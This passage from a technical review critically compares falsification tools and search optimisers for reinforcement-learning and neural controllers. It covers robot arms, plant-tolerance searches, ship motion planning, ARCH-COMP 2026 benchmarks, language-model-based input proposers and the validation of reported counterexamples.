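Shi and colleagues tested their own tool, Synthify, only against Ψ-TaLiRo with its default annealing optimiser. They left out Breach and ARIsTEO. ARIsTEO would have been an especially useful comparison because it also searches on an approximation. They chose systems already known to fail under some conditions, so the 100% success rate applies only to such systems. These limits don't make the measurements wrong, but the study doesn't compare Synthify with the best search that Ψ-TaLiRo's users could run.

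Later studies that might have used Synthify as a baseline chose other tools. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) covers controllers trained with DDPG, TD3, A2C and PPO, but its falsification experiments use only S-TaLiRo. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier against Ψ-TaLiRo's random sampling and entrants in the yearly competition, but no controller in their benchmarks is documented as trained with RL.

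Other researchers copy the whole system, including the plant. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* uses neural networks or decision trees for this. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how fast the state changes, turns the result into explicit formulas, and uses optimal control to compute an input that should cause a violation. Such a copy could also save the time spent simulating the plant, which was two-thirds of Synthify's total, but it has to reproduce the plant's behaviour as well as the controller's.

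## Evolutionary search and annealing on robot, vehicle and ship controllers

Shi and colleagues used annealing in both of the tools they compared, so their results don't show whether another optimiser would have done better. Three other groups varied the search method on RL controllers for robot arms, for vehicles and other plants whose physical properties change, and for ships.

Dual annealing did best on the robot arms, but that comparison included no evolutionary method. CMA-ES beat annealing on the changing plants, but so did random search, so the way the researchers scored candidates probably explains the result. CMA-ES and annealing did equally well on ships. These results are too few and too different to rank the two methods.

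### Robot arms

Zhou and colleagues compared random search, Nelder–Mead and dual annealing on the PPO and TRPO controllers for their eight Isaac Sim tasks. The search varied the starting position of an object or target, and the requirement, written as an STL formula, was that the controller complete the task. They ran each method 30 times on each controller, with up to 300 simulations per run.

Dual annealing did best overall, with a noticeable lead on most tasks. The exceptions were ball pushing and peg-in-hole with the TRPO controllers, where random search succeeded in one more run out of 30, a difference well within chance. Nelder–Mead did poorly.

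The controllers' normal success rates indicate where random search should be enough to find failures. According to the project's page, also called *RQ2*, most controllers completed their task in over 90% of 100 random attempts, and the PPO controller for opening a door did so in 89%. At an 11% failure rate, random search needs about nine simulations on average to find a failure. Even at a 2% failure rate, it would find one in 99.8% of 300-simulation runs. If the searches used the same requirements and starting ranges, dual annealing could have found failures in many more runs than random search only on controllers that fail from fewer than about 1% of random starts.

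The small search space probably helped dual annealing. With three coordinates, each temperature step in SciPy's routine takes six simulations, so a run of 300 simulations allows up to 50 steps, or fewer if the local search uses part of the budget. By the fiftieth step, the routine rejects any point whose robustness is worse by more than about 0.06. With ten parameters, the same budget runs out while the routine still accepts points that are worse by more than 1. Dual annealing can therefore be a guided search on a robot arm but close to random sampling on a system with more parameters.

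Zhou and colleagues suggest that Nelder–Mead got stuck in local minima. SciPy's version makes this likely, because it starts from one point, changes each coordinate by only 5% at first and never restarts. For an object 40 centimetres from the origin, the first steps are 2 centimetres long.

A hypothetical example shows how restarts alone could produce the reported order. Suppose 0.2% of starting positions make the arm fail, and robustness decreases towards them across a surrounding region that covers 10% of the search space.

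- Nelder–Mead starts once, so it succeeds in about 10% of runs.
- Random search succeeds in 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰ = 45% of runs.
- A local search that restarts from a random point every 30 simulations gets ten starts, so it succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of runs.

This matches the order in the experiment, although the example doesn't include annealing's rule for accepting worse points. Dual annealing differs from the third method because it starts a new local search mostly after a jump that improves on the best result so far. But a version of Nelder–Mead with restarts might have come much closer to dual annealing. Breach's Global Nelder–Mead, which chooses its starting points from 100 earlier samples, was the most successful of the four optimisers that Song and colleagues ran on RL controllers.

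### How far the plant can change

Zhou and colleagues also added random noise to the arms' commands, and the success rate fell by less than 5% on most tasks. This success rate measures the typical effect of a disturbance. In their tolerance study, Zhang and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change to the plant that makes an RL controller violate its requirement. For example, a controller may keep a pole upright when the cart is pushed with a force of 10 newtons but drop it at 20. The search tries to find the smallest force above 10 newtons that makes the controller fail.

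The search has two layers:

1. The upper layer proposes changed plants, such as a cart with a different mass and pushing force.
2. The lower layer runs an ordinary falsification search on each changed plant and returns the lowest robustness it finds.
3. The upper layer scores each plant using that robustness and the plant's distance from the original, then proposes new plants.

The lower layer continues searching after it finds a first violation, because the size of the violation helps guide the upper layer. The distance is Euclidean and normalised, so parameters with different units can be combined.

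The study covered six systems. The cart-pole controller was trained with DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the future reward of each command in a fixed set and picks the command with the highest estimate.

| System | Simulator | RL controller | Requirement | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | OpenAI Gym | DQN | Keep pole angle and cart position within limits | Cart mass, pole mass, pole length, pushing force |
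| Lunar lander | OpenAI Gym | PPO | Limit tilt and approach the target while descending | Wind, turbulence, gravity |
| Car on a circle | PyBullet | PPO variant | Stay between the walls | Force, speed response, steering response |
| Car on a track | PyBullet | PPO variant | Stay between the walls | Speed response, steering response |
| Cruise control | Simulink | SAC | Keep a safe distance | Car mass, front car's lowest and highest acceleration |
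| Water tank | Simulink | TD3 | Limit the error in the water level | Inflow rate, outflow rate |

The cruise control and water tank controllers came from Song and colleagues' collection.

Each run of the two-layer search tested 100 plants with 100 simulations each, using CMA-ES in both layers. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues ran single-layer searches with the same 10,000 simulations, using Ψ-TaLiRo with dual annealing for the Python systems and Breach with CMA-ES for the Simulink ones. They ran every method three times on each system.

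Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues also tried random sampling in the upper layer in an earlier version of the study, *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023). "Robustness" in that title means tolerance to changes in the plant, not the STL score. The table combines the two versions and gives the distance of the closest violation found in any of the three runs, so lower is better.

| System | Existing tool, one layer | Random upper layer (2023) | CMA-ES upper layer | CMA-ES with extra guidance |
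|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.26 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | 0.143 | 0.13 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car on a track | 0.191 | 0.15 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control | Could not run | 0.15 | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.34 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

Combining the versions seems reasonable because, for four of the six systems, CMA-ES found the same number of violations in both. The later paper probably reused those runs, which varied two plant parameters at a time. The comparison is less certain for the car on a track and the water tank, because their figures differ between versions.

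### Optimiser or scoring rule?

The two-layer search with CMA-ES found closer violations than Ψ-TaLiRo with dual annealing on all four Python systems. Random sampling in the upper layer also beat Ψ-TaLiRo on all four, so the choice of upper-layer optimiser can't be the main reason for the better results.

Breach was tested only on the water tank, because its implementation couldn't represent the changes needed for cruise control. Breach and the two-layer search both used CMA-ES, and the closest violations they found were almost equally far from the original plant, at 0.299 and 0.296. With the same optimiser, the second layer made almost no difference on this one system.

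The more likely cause of the gap on the Python systems is the score. The one-layer tools minimised the sum of distance and robustness, which can lead them away from the violations they are supposed to find. Suppose three plants have these values:

| Plant | Distance | Robustness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Small change | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| Large change | 0.45 | −0.60 | −0.15 |

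The engineer wants to find the small change, but it scores worse than both the large change and the unchanged plant, which is safe. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for why the one-layer search missed violations close to the original plant. A score that ranked every violation ahead of every safe plant, and then ranked violations by distance, would make the comparison with Ψ-TaLiRo and Breach more informative.

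The last column of the results table shows the effect of adding a similarity measure to the robustness score. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the worst trajectory on the changed plant and the worst trajectory on the original. On the car track, two changes at nearly equal distances had almost the same robustness, 0.130 and 0.125, but their similarities were 0.900 and 0.995. The combined score therefore clearly favours the first change, which altered the car's behaviour more. Searching with the combined score found closer violations on four systems, but not on cruise control or the water tank. Each method was run only three times, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

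### CMA-ES against random sampling

The 2023 experiments are a cleaner test of CMA-ES because only the upper layer's optimiser changed. Random sampling found more violating plants on five of the six RL controllers in the table. But CMA-ES's closest violation, averaged over the three runs, was nearer than random sampling's on five of the six, for example 0.05 against 0.12 for the lunar lander.

CMA-ES found fewer violations because it concentrated on the boundary between safe and unsafe plants, where many samples are still safe. Random sampling might therefore work just as well for finding any counterexample, but CMA-ES would be better for finding the smallest dangerous change.

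Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three or four plant parameters on four of these systems. The gap in average closest distance shifted in favour of CMA-ES on all four, growing from 0.07 to 0.11 for cruise control. This is expected because 100 random points cover a larger space more thinly, but three runs per system are weak evidence.

They also mapped robustness over a grid of 400 plants for each controller. Robustness often declined smoothly from safe to unsafe plants with the conventional controllers, but changed more abruptly with the RL controllers. With the SAC cruise controller, for instance, it dropped suddenly when the front car's maximum acceleration was about 0.17. This gives some support to Song and colleagues' suggestion that RL controllers have more difficult robustness landscapes. But the maps vary the plant, not the input signal, and each point depends on how well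 the lower-layer search did.

Abrupt changes didn't always make CMA-ES fail either. Zhang and colleagues single out a conventional PID controller for the cart-pole, on which CMA-ES did badly because the landscape was flat in the safe region and then fell sharply. The shape of the landscape affects the optimiser's performance more than the type of controller does.

Song and colleagues could not falsify the TD3 water tank controller with any of their four optimisers, but it failed once the tank's flow rates changed enough. They also could not falsify the DDPG fuel controller, and it did not fail on any of the 600 changed plants in the 2023 tests. Those plants had sensor errors within ranges set by Toyota, which released the fuel model.

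### Ships that train on their own failures

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, used falsification to produce training scenarios for a PPO ship controller. They compared CMA-ES, simulated annealing and particle swarm optimisation. A particle swarm is a group of candidate inputs that move through the search space. Each candidate x has a velocity v and updates both:

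v ← ωv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v.

Here p is the best input the candidate has found, g is the best input the whole swarm has found, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and ω, c₁ and c₂ are constants. The candidates therefore move towards good inputs while keeping some of their earlier motion.

The simulated ship must reach a goal while giving way to another ship. If a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter lasts for 60 seconds, the controlled ship must turn by at least 20 degrees between 60 and 135 seconds after the encounter begins. It must also be off a collision course at some point between 60 and 210 seconds. The search chooses the other ship's acceleration and turning acceleration at each of 80 steps, 15 seconds apart. This gives 160 parameters, but some of the other ship's commands are fixed during an encounter because it must also follow traffic rules.

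This requirement has the trigger-and-response form, for which ordinary robustness guides the search poorly. Müller and colleagues score the two parts separately, so that the search is directed first towards causing an encounter and then towards making the controlled ship respond badly. They also convert every margin into seconds by dividing it by the fastest rate at which it can change. At a top speed of 15 metres per second and a top turning rate of 0.015 radians per second, 300 metres and 17 degrees both count as 20 seconds.

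In every training iteration, the optimiser searches for failures in 16 new scenarios, running up to 320 simulations for each. The resulting scenarios go into a pool of the latest 1,024, from which PPO draws at random for training. Müller and colleagues trained ten controllers this way and ten baseline controllers on random scenarios, each for 20 million steps. They tested them on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 from the falsification pools.

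| Result | Baseline | CMA-ES | Particle swarm | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios: reached the goal | 75.1% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 44.3% |
| Random scenarios: had to give way | 21.0% | 37.6% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Random scenarios: complied when giving way | 78.3% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Random scenarios: complied overall | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Falsification scenarios: complied when giving way | 35.9% | 73.3% | 72.0% | 71.7% |

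Training on failures clearly improved behaviour in encounters, but the choice of optimiser made little difference. In random scenarios, CMA-ES had the highest compliance when giving way, 0.8 percentage points above annealing. With ten controllers per method and the published spreads, that difference has a p-value of about 0.45. Annealing had the highest average robustness in the same encounters, but that lead could also be due to chance.

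The tie may be due to the small budget of 320 simulations for 160 parameters. If CMA-ES used its standard population of 19, it ran for about 17 generations, and more than 99% of its final covariance matrix would still come from the initial guess. It therefore had almost no chance to learn which commands work together, which is its main advantage over simpler methods.

The study also lacks a baseline that picks the worst of 320 random scenarios. The existing baseline trains on random scenarios without selection, so the results show that hard scenarios help but not that finding them requires an optimiser.

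### Did training make the ships harder to falsify?

How much harder the retrained controllers are to falsify depends on the search method. In random scenarios, the baseline controllers broke the rules 4.3% of the time and those retrained with CMA-ES 3.7%, so random search would need about 23 simulations on average to falsify the baseline and 27 to falsify the retrained controllers. The difference is small because the retrained ships complied more often in each encounter but also had to give way in many more scenarios.

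The change was much larger in scenarios designed to cause trouble, where the baseline controllers broke the rules 42% of the time and the retrained ones about 13%. The retrained controllers had an advantage because they learned from this kind of scenario, but memorising specific test scenarios probably contributed little. The test scenarios came from the training pools of 30 controllers, so only about one in 30 came from any given controller's own pool.

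Müller and colleagues didn't run a new search against the finished controllers, which would have been the most direct test. At a failure rate of 13%, such a search would still have many failures to find. The retrained ships behaved more safely and made larger evasive turns, but the share of random scenarios in which they reached their goal fell from 75% to about 45%. An engineer might not accept that drop in exchange for safer behaviour. A different balance of rewards might have reduced it, because all the controllers used PPO settings tuned for the baseline.

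### Evolutionary search against annealing

Three studies compared an evolutionary method with annealing on RL controllers, but only the ship study kept the rest of the search the same.

| Study | Methods | Search parameters | Simulations per search | Outcome | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, five controllers with mixed results | CMA-ES in Breach, annealing in S-TaLiRo | Not reported | 300 | 39 successes against 2 in 150 runs each | Tool, possibly input format |
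| Zhang and colleagues, four Python systems | Two-layer CMA-ES, dual annealing in Ψ-TaLiRo | Plant changes and starting conditions | 10,000 | CMA-ES found closer violations on all four | Number of layers, score |
| Müller and colleagues | CMA-ES, annealing | Up to 160 | 320 | No clear difference | None apparent |

CMA-ES did better only where the set-ups differed, which is a reason for caution about the larger gaps. The tie under matched set-ups doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, because the ship study ran very few simulations per parameter and measured the controllers after training, not how often each optimiser found a violation.

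**Number of parameters.** With two plant parameters, random sampling did about as well as CMA-ES unless the aim was to find the smallest change. With 160 parameters and few simulations, the optimisers performed alike. CMA-ES most plausibly has an advantage with perhaps five to 20 parameters and at least several hundred simulations. Many control problems with input signals are this size, but Song and colleagues' experiment is the only one here that may fall in that range.

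A larger simulation budget gives CMA-ES time to adapt the shape of its sampling distribution and annealing time to cool. With 10,000 simulations and four parameters, SciPy's annealing can complete over 1,000 temperature steps, by which time it rejects almost every worse point. Zhang and colleagues' annealing runs therefore probably didn't fail from lack of cooling, which is another reason to suspect that the score caused the failures.

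Changing the units of robustness affects annealing but not CMA-ES, so CMA-ES should have an advantage when the robustness margins are very large or small compared with the annealing temperature. Müller and colleagues converted the margins to seconds, which gives them a common scale and may have removed some of annealing's usual disadvantage. None of the three studies tested this by changing only the units.

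Evolutionary search isn't reliably better than random sampling either, at least when any violation counts. On the TD3 water tank controller, for example, Zhang and colleagues found 90 violating plants in three runs with random sampling and 45 with CMA-ES.

A direct comparison could start from Müller and colleagues' released code, freeze the ten baseline controllers, and run CMA-ES, annealing and random search on each, with the same starting positions and score. Using ten control points per command instead of 80 would reduce the search to 20 parameters, and a budget of 3,000 simulations would give CMA-ES time to adapt. Repeating the runs with the margins multiplied by 100 would show how much of any difference comes from annealing's sensitivity to units.

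## What the yearly falsification competition adds

ARCH-COMP compares more falsification tools on shared models than any study of RL controllers has. Eight tools took part in the 2026 edition, and Khandait and colleagues published the results in July. But the competition's neural-controller benchmarks are not RL benchmarks. The network that controls the levitating magnet was trained without a reward, and how the steam condenser's network was trained is undocumented.

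The competition can't show how often a tool would falsify an RL controller, or which tool would do it best. Effects that come from the requirement or the input format should carry over better to RL controllers, because they don't depend on how a network was trained. The competition also includes a random-search baseline, which Song and colleagues and Shi and colleagues left out of their falsification runs.

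### How the 2026 edition worked

Five of the models have conventional controllers: an automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a line of five cars, an F-16 and a pacemaker. The other models are the magnet, the condenser and five synthetic networks. All the models together have 30 requirements, counting a second version of the magnet's main requirement.

The entrants ran their own tools on their own machines. They could skip requirements, and many did. Khandait and colleagues named no winner, since no tool had a clear advantage over all the others.

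Some results in the 2025 report come from earlier years. Ψ-TaLiRo's team submitted nothing new, so the report reuses its earlier results, and the random-search figures for the magnet have not changed since at least 2024. An empty cell in the results means that nobody reported a result, not that a tool failed. Nobody ran random search with free input signals on four of the requirements, including the harder version for the magnet and the only one for the condenser (Khandait, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025*).

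### The magnet controller

The magnet has to follow a reference position between 1 and 3. Whenever its error exceeds a tolerance, the error must come back within the tolerance in at most two seconds and then stay there for one second. At a reference of 2, the tolerance is 0.065 in the standard version and 0.085 in the harder one. The larger tolerance makes the requirement harder to falsify because the controller can meet it more easily.

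The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the mean number of simulations per success in brackets. The validator did not confirm ARIsTEO's and ATheNA's counterexamples for this model.

| Method | Free inputs, standard | Free inputs, harder | Fixed inputs, standard | Fixed inputs, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 10 (38.6) | No entry | 10 (277.2) | No entry |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 0 | 10 (129.2) | 4 (357.8) |
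| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | 0 | 10 (52.9) | 1 (305.0) |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 9 (326.1) | 10 (126.6) | 5 (808.8) |
| GLLMPro | No entry | No entry | 10 (158.2) | 10 (170.1) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, ConBO-LS | 10 (366.9) | 0 | 10 (75.9) | 0 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, Part-X | 10 (15.2) | No entry | 10 (145.8) | No entry |

On the standard requirement with free inputs, random search needed on average about half as many simulations as ForeSee and a tenth as many as ConBO-LS, Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimiser. The difference between random search and ForeSee may be due to chance, since their medians were close, at 27 and 32.

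The gap between random search and ConBO-LS is too large to be chance, but it is probably weak evidence about Bayesian optimisation. Random search needed 38.6 simulations on average, which implies that about 2.6% of its inputs violated the requirement. At that rate, the 100 points that ConBO-LS samples first would include a violation 93% of the time, yet at least five of its ten runs needed 236 simulations or more. Part-X, the other Ψ-TaLiRo optimiser, had a median of 16, so at least half of its successes came from its 20 starting samples. The methods almost certainly did not sample the same inputs, even though Khandait and colleagues describe one input format for both Ψ-TaLiRo optimisers.

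With fixed inputs, the order reverses, and ConBO-LS needs far fewer simulations than random search. But this isn't evidence for its statistical model either. Its median was 83 simulations, so at least five of its runs succeeded before the model had chosen any inputs.

The tools' results differ much more on the harder version. With free inputs, ForeSee succeeded in nine of ten runs, while ARIsTEO, ATheNA and ConBO-LS never did. With fixed inputs, GLLMPro succeeded ten times and ForeSee five, a difference that is significant on its own (Fisher's test, p = 0.03) but not after correcting for comparisons between all pairs of tools. ForeSee's results on this version also vary by year, with six successes in 2024 and eight in 2025.

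The missing entry for random search matters most here. If only 0.15% of inputs violated the harder version, random search would succeed in nine of ten runs, as ForeSee did. The other tools found no violations, which suggests that violations are rarer than that, but those tools may have searched different signals. A few thousand random simulations would show whether random search can match ForeSee.

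### What random search shows about a benchmark

With free inputs, random search succeeded in all ten runs on 12 of the 18 requirements it attempted. Matching that result on those 12 is not evidence that a tool's guidance helps, although the tool's speed might be.

Random search never falsified the transmission's speed limit of 120 under either input rule, while two of the newer tools falsified it in every fixed-input run. Requirements like this one can be used to test whether guiding the search helps.

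The input format also affects how hard a requirement is to falsify. On the magnet's standard requirement, random search needed about seven times as many simulations with fixed inputs as with free ones. This is probably because free inputs let the reference jump every three seconds, while fixed inputs have three segments and so allow only two jumps. Each jump is another chance to find the controller failing to settle. The same should apply to an RL controller that must follow a changing reference.

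A comparison on RL controllers could report how hard each requirement is to falsify, as *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* does. The paper defines a requirement's "degree of difficulty" as the percentage of random simulations that violate it, and uses 2,000 simulations to measure this for most of its test cases. Readers can use the percentage to estimate how random search would perform at any simulation budget.

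### The steam condenser

The steam condenser is known to be unsafe, but no tool that reported a result on it in 2026 falsified it. Breach falsified it in 2021 by searching over square pulses. In 2025, a tool called FReaK falsified it in all ten runs with free inputs, after an average of 45.1 simulations. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so the latest tables make this controller look harder to falsify than it is.

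FReaK learns a model of the whole system from simulations. It transforms the measured signals so that their evolution is approximately linear, then computes which trajectories the linear model can reach. An exact solver finds the trajectory with the lowest robustness, and FReaK simulates the corresponding input on the real system. If the simulation satisfies the requirement, FReaK refits the model with the new data added.

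FReaK performed better than any other tool in the competition on the two neural controllers. With free inputs, it falsified the magnet's standard requirement in all ten runs after 2.0 simulations on average, and the harder version after 30.9. The magnet may suit FReaK's linear approximation unusually well because its network is meant to cancel the plant's nonlinearity. An RL controller that switches abruptly between extreme commands would be harder to approximate with a linear model.

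### Searching with decision trees

FlexiFal, which entered the competition with its decision-tree method, learns a map from inputs to robustness instead of a model of the dynamics. The method works as follows:

1. Simulate a set of random inputs and compute the robustness of each.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts robustness from the input values. Each branch asks whether one value is above or below a threshold.
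3. Find the leaf with negative predicted robustness or, if there is none, the leaf closest to zero.
4. Trace the path back to the root. Its conditions define a box in the input space, for example "the first throttle value is above 80 and the second brake value is below 30".
5. Simulate random inputs from that box. If none violates the requirement, add the results to the data and fit a new tree.

In the tool's own evaluation, this method falsified 33 of 37 requirements. It usually needed more simulations than other tools to find a first counterexample, but few additional ones to find more. On the F-16, it took 400 simulations to find one counterexample and 500 to find 50. This helps engineers who want to see the full range of a controller's failures.

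The boxes work well for violations that depend on a few values being high or low. A violation that depends on values alternating, like the condenser's, is harder to isolate with one threshold at a time. FlexiFal had no entries for the magnet or the condenser, and its developers don't describe any of their test systems as having an RL controller.

### Reinforcement learning as the searcher

CRLFal trains a DDPG agent to choose the input while the simulation runs, as Akazaki and colleagues did in 2018. Its main change is to the reward. For an "always" requirement, robustness depends only on the worst moment so far. If a car came within 5 units of its speed limit at eight seconds, getting within 9 units at twelve seconds doesn't change the score, so the agent learns nothing from its latest choice. CRLFal instead rewards each step according to how much the system's current behaviour contributes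 to a violation.

In the competition, CRLFal attempted 16 requirements on the transmission and the five cars, all with conventional controllers. It falsified 15 of them in every run and the other in eight of ten runs, with a limit of 100 simulations instead of 1,500. It needed 30.7 simulations on average to break the 120 speed limit, which random search never broke.

Learning can't explain all of CRLFal's results. On three of the five-car requirements, CRLFal needed only four or five simulations on average, against 12 to 37 for random search. DDPG trains here on batches of 64 recorded steps. If the agent picks one input per segment, each simulation of the cars supplies 20 steps, so the first full batch is ready only after the fourth simulation. The early successes may occur because an untrained network tends to give similar outputs throughout a simulation, which keeps the pedals almost still,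 while random search moves them every five seconds. Running CRLFal with learning switched off would test this explanation.

### Optimal control on a learned model

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, from February 2026, tests its method, FalConN, only on the magnet. The solver that computes an input from the learned formulas needs a smooth function, so FalConN replaces the minimum of the margins a₁, a₂, … with

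−(1/k) log(e^(−ka₁) + e^(−ka₂) + …),

where a larger k gives a closer approximation. The experiments used k = 2, which is crude for margins this small. For 100 equal margins of 0.05, the formula gives about −2.25, a clear violation where there is none. FalConN checks every candidate on the real system, so the error can waste an experiment but can't produce a false counterexample.

FalConN had a budget of ten experiments per run. It falsified the standard requirement in all ten runs after 3.0 experiments on average, and the harder version after 2.4. It falsified a third requirement, which describes how the magnet settles in its first three seconds, in six runs.

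However, the comparison with the competition's tools is not fair. FalConN could change the reference every 0.2 seconds, while the competition requires at least three seconds between jumps even under its free rule. FalConN's counterexamples rely on these frequent changes. If the reference jumps between 1 and 3 twice a second, no controller can stay close to it for a full second, because the magnet can't move instantly. That would also explain why the harder version took no more experiments than the standard one. These counterexamples show that the requirement is unreasonable for such inputs, but they don't reveal a fault in the network.

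### Language models that propose inputs

Two recent tools replace the optimiser with a large language model. GLLMPro, new in the 2026 competition, gives GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the signals, and the robustness of the inputs tried so far. GPT-5 returns up to eight candidate inputs at a time, and GLLMPro discards duplicates and invalid ones before simulating the rest. In 2026, it was the only tool to falsify the magnet's harder requirement in all ten runs.

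Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published LLM-Falsifier in September 2026. It prompts a language model for one input at a time and includes the last ten results in the prompt. Using GPT-5 mini with free inputs, it ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competition's tools, including two ties with FReaK. Tools were ranked by falsification rate, then by speed. On six requirements, every run found a counterexample in its first simulation.

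A numerical optimiser has only the input ranges to work with at that point. A language model given the names "throttle" for an input and "speed" for the output can suggest trying full throttle without braking. This uses the kind of prior knowledge that ATheNA's developers add by hand.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested what the extra information contributes by adding it in stages to prompts for the smaller GPT-5 nano. The first prompt contained only numbered inputs, their ranges and past robustness values. The second added signal names and the requirement, and the third added output values over time. The fourth added the moment that determined the robustness, such as when the car's speed peaked. The table shows successes out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets.

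| Requirement | Numbers only | With names and requirement | With outputs | With decisive moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed limit of 120 | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| Transmission: speed limit of 50 at low engine speed | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| Five cars: maximum gap | 10 (11.4) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.1) | 10 (1.0) |
| Five cars: one gap must follow another | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
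| Magnet: standard and harder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Magnet: first three seconds | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Names help most when they directly suggest the answer. For the speed limit at low engine speed, full throttle is the wrong answer, and the model improved mainly after it received data on how the car had responded. On the fourth requirement, names made the search worse, perhaps because they suggested a plausible strategy that didn't work.

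LLM-Falsifier may have succeeded instantly on the magnet's first three seconds because it started at one end of the input range. It can't have relied on names, since the first prompt had none. In the fixed-input results, random search succeeded in eight of ten runs, after 457.1 simulations on average, so about 0.12% of inputs violate the requirement. Only the first of the three segments matters in the first three seconds, so the violating values fill about 0.12% of the range of a single number. They are most likely at one end of that range, where random sampling seldom lands but a language model or a corner search might well begin. The baselines included neither corner sampling nor hybrid corner-random search, so it isn't clear how many of LLM-Falsifier's other quick successes a method needing much less computation would match.

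Memorization is another possible explanation. The transmission has been a public benchmark for about a decade, so the language models' training data may include it, or even its counterexamples. Researchers could measure the effect of the names by swapping the labels "throttle" and "brake" in the prompt, and the effect of memorization by testing the models on a new plant with equally clear names.

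Even GPT-5 mini falsified the magnet's standard requirement in only one run of ten, at the 97th simulation, and it never falsified the harder version or the condenser. The names "reference" and "position" don't indicate which sequence of changes will stop the magnet from settling. LLM-Falsifier's limit of 100 simulations also hurt its results. GLLMPro's median on the standard requirement was 113 simulations, so at least half of its runs would have failed under the same limit.

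### Would the newer methods work on RL controllers?

None of these results for FlexiFal, CRLFal, FalConN, GLLMPro or LLM-Falsifier involves a controller known to have been trained with reinforcement learning. The methods need only simulations, so they could run on such a controller without much change, but they may lose some of their advantages.

Signal names describe the plant, not the neural network controller. In cruise control, a language model would probably suggest making the front car brake hard, which is a sensible test of any controller. But if the RL controller handles hard braking well and fails after some odd sequence of gentle changes, that failure can't be predicted from the names, and the language model has to learn from robustness values like any other optimiser.

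Song and colleagues' cruise controllers would make a good first test of a language model's guesses. Their TD3 and SAC controllers share a plant and a requirement, yet Breach's two optimisers ranked in opposite orders on them. A language model given only the names and the requirement would start with the same guesses for both, so any difference in its first few results would come from the controllers. Running random search and a corner search on the same inputs would show whether the model's guesses were better than those of simpler methods.

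## Checking reported violations, unequal conditions and failed searches

The reliability of a comparison depends on whether the reported counterexamples are real and whether the tools searched under equal conditions. Counterexamples are fairly easy to check, because anyone with the same model can simulate the input again. Unequal conditions are harder to spot, and a search that finds no violation is the hardest result to interpret.

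### Replaying the counterexamples

Until 2021, ARCH-COMP collected only statistics such as success rates. Since then, entrants have also submitted the falsifying inputs themselves, in a file with one row per run. The organisers simulate each input on a reference model and check whether:

- the input stays within the allowed ranges;
- the resulting behaviour violates the requirement;
- the reported robustness value agrees with the verdict.

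In the first year, Ernst and colleagues did not check, among other things, whether a signal had the prescribed shape or whether the published success rates and simulation counts were right. A tool that changed the throttle more often than the fixed format allows could therefore have passed.

Even so, that first round uncovered several mistakes. Breach's developers had mistyped a requirement for the five cars, so both inputs they submitted for it failed the check. A file in the shared repository gave the transmission's brake limit as 350 instead of 325. The validator had also inherited a wrong setting from one of the tools, which made it reject correct results from others.

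Because simulations differ slightly between machines, the organisers accepted a reported violation even if the replay gave a small positive robustness. The allowance was 1.2 for the transmission's speed limit of 120, and 0.1 for the magnet, which Ernst and colleagues call "somewhat loose". With the magnet's allowance, the validator would have confirmed any input that a tool reported as violating the standard requirement. By the usual definition, the robustness of that requirement can't exceed the position error it tolerates, which is at most 0.005 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.095, so even perfect tracking would score below 0.1.

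Khandait and colleagues describe two mismatches from 2026. In one, a fuel-control requirement allows throttle values below 61.2 degrees but not 61.2 itself. ARIsTEO's inputs stayed just under the limit, but exporting them with too few digits rounded them up to 61.2, so the validator rejected them. The organisers had limited the precision to keep the files small. Exporting 17 significant digits would preserve standard double-precision values exactly.

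The second mismatch came from FalCAuN, which evaluated requirements only at sampled moments. Suppose the gap between two cars must reach 15 at some point, and its values at 0, 5 and 10 seconds are 14, 14.5 and 14. FalCAuN would report a violation based on these samples, but the report would be false if the gap reached 15.2 at seven seconds. FalCAuN can now use the highest and lowest values between samples, but this doesn't fully solve the problem for requirements with nested time windows. The validator did not confirm FalCAuN's results on one such requirement for the five cars.

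A submission should include everything needed to replay the RL controller: the input signal, the exact checkpoint, the controller's update interval and the solver settings. If the controller draws its commands at random, a single replay isn't enough to check the violation, so the submission should also report how many of, say, 100 replays violate the requirement.

### Running the tools again

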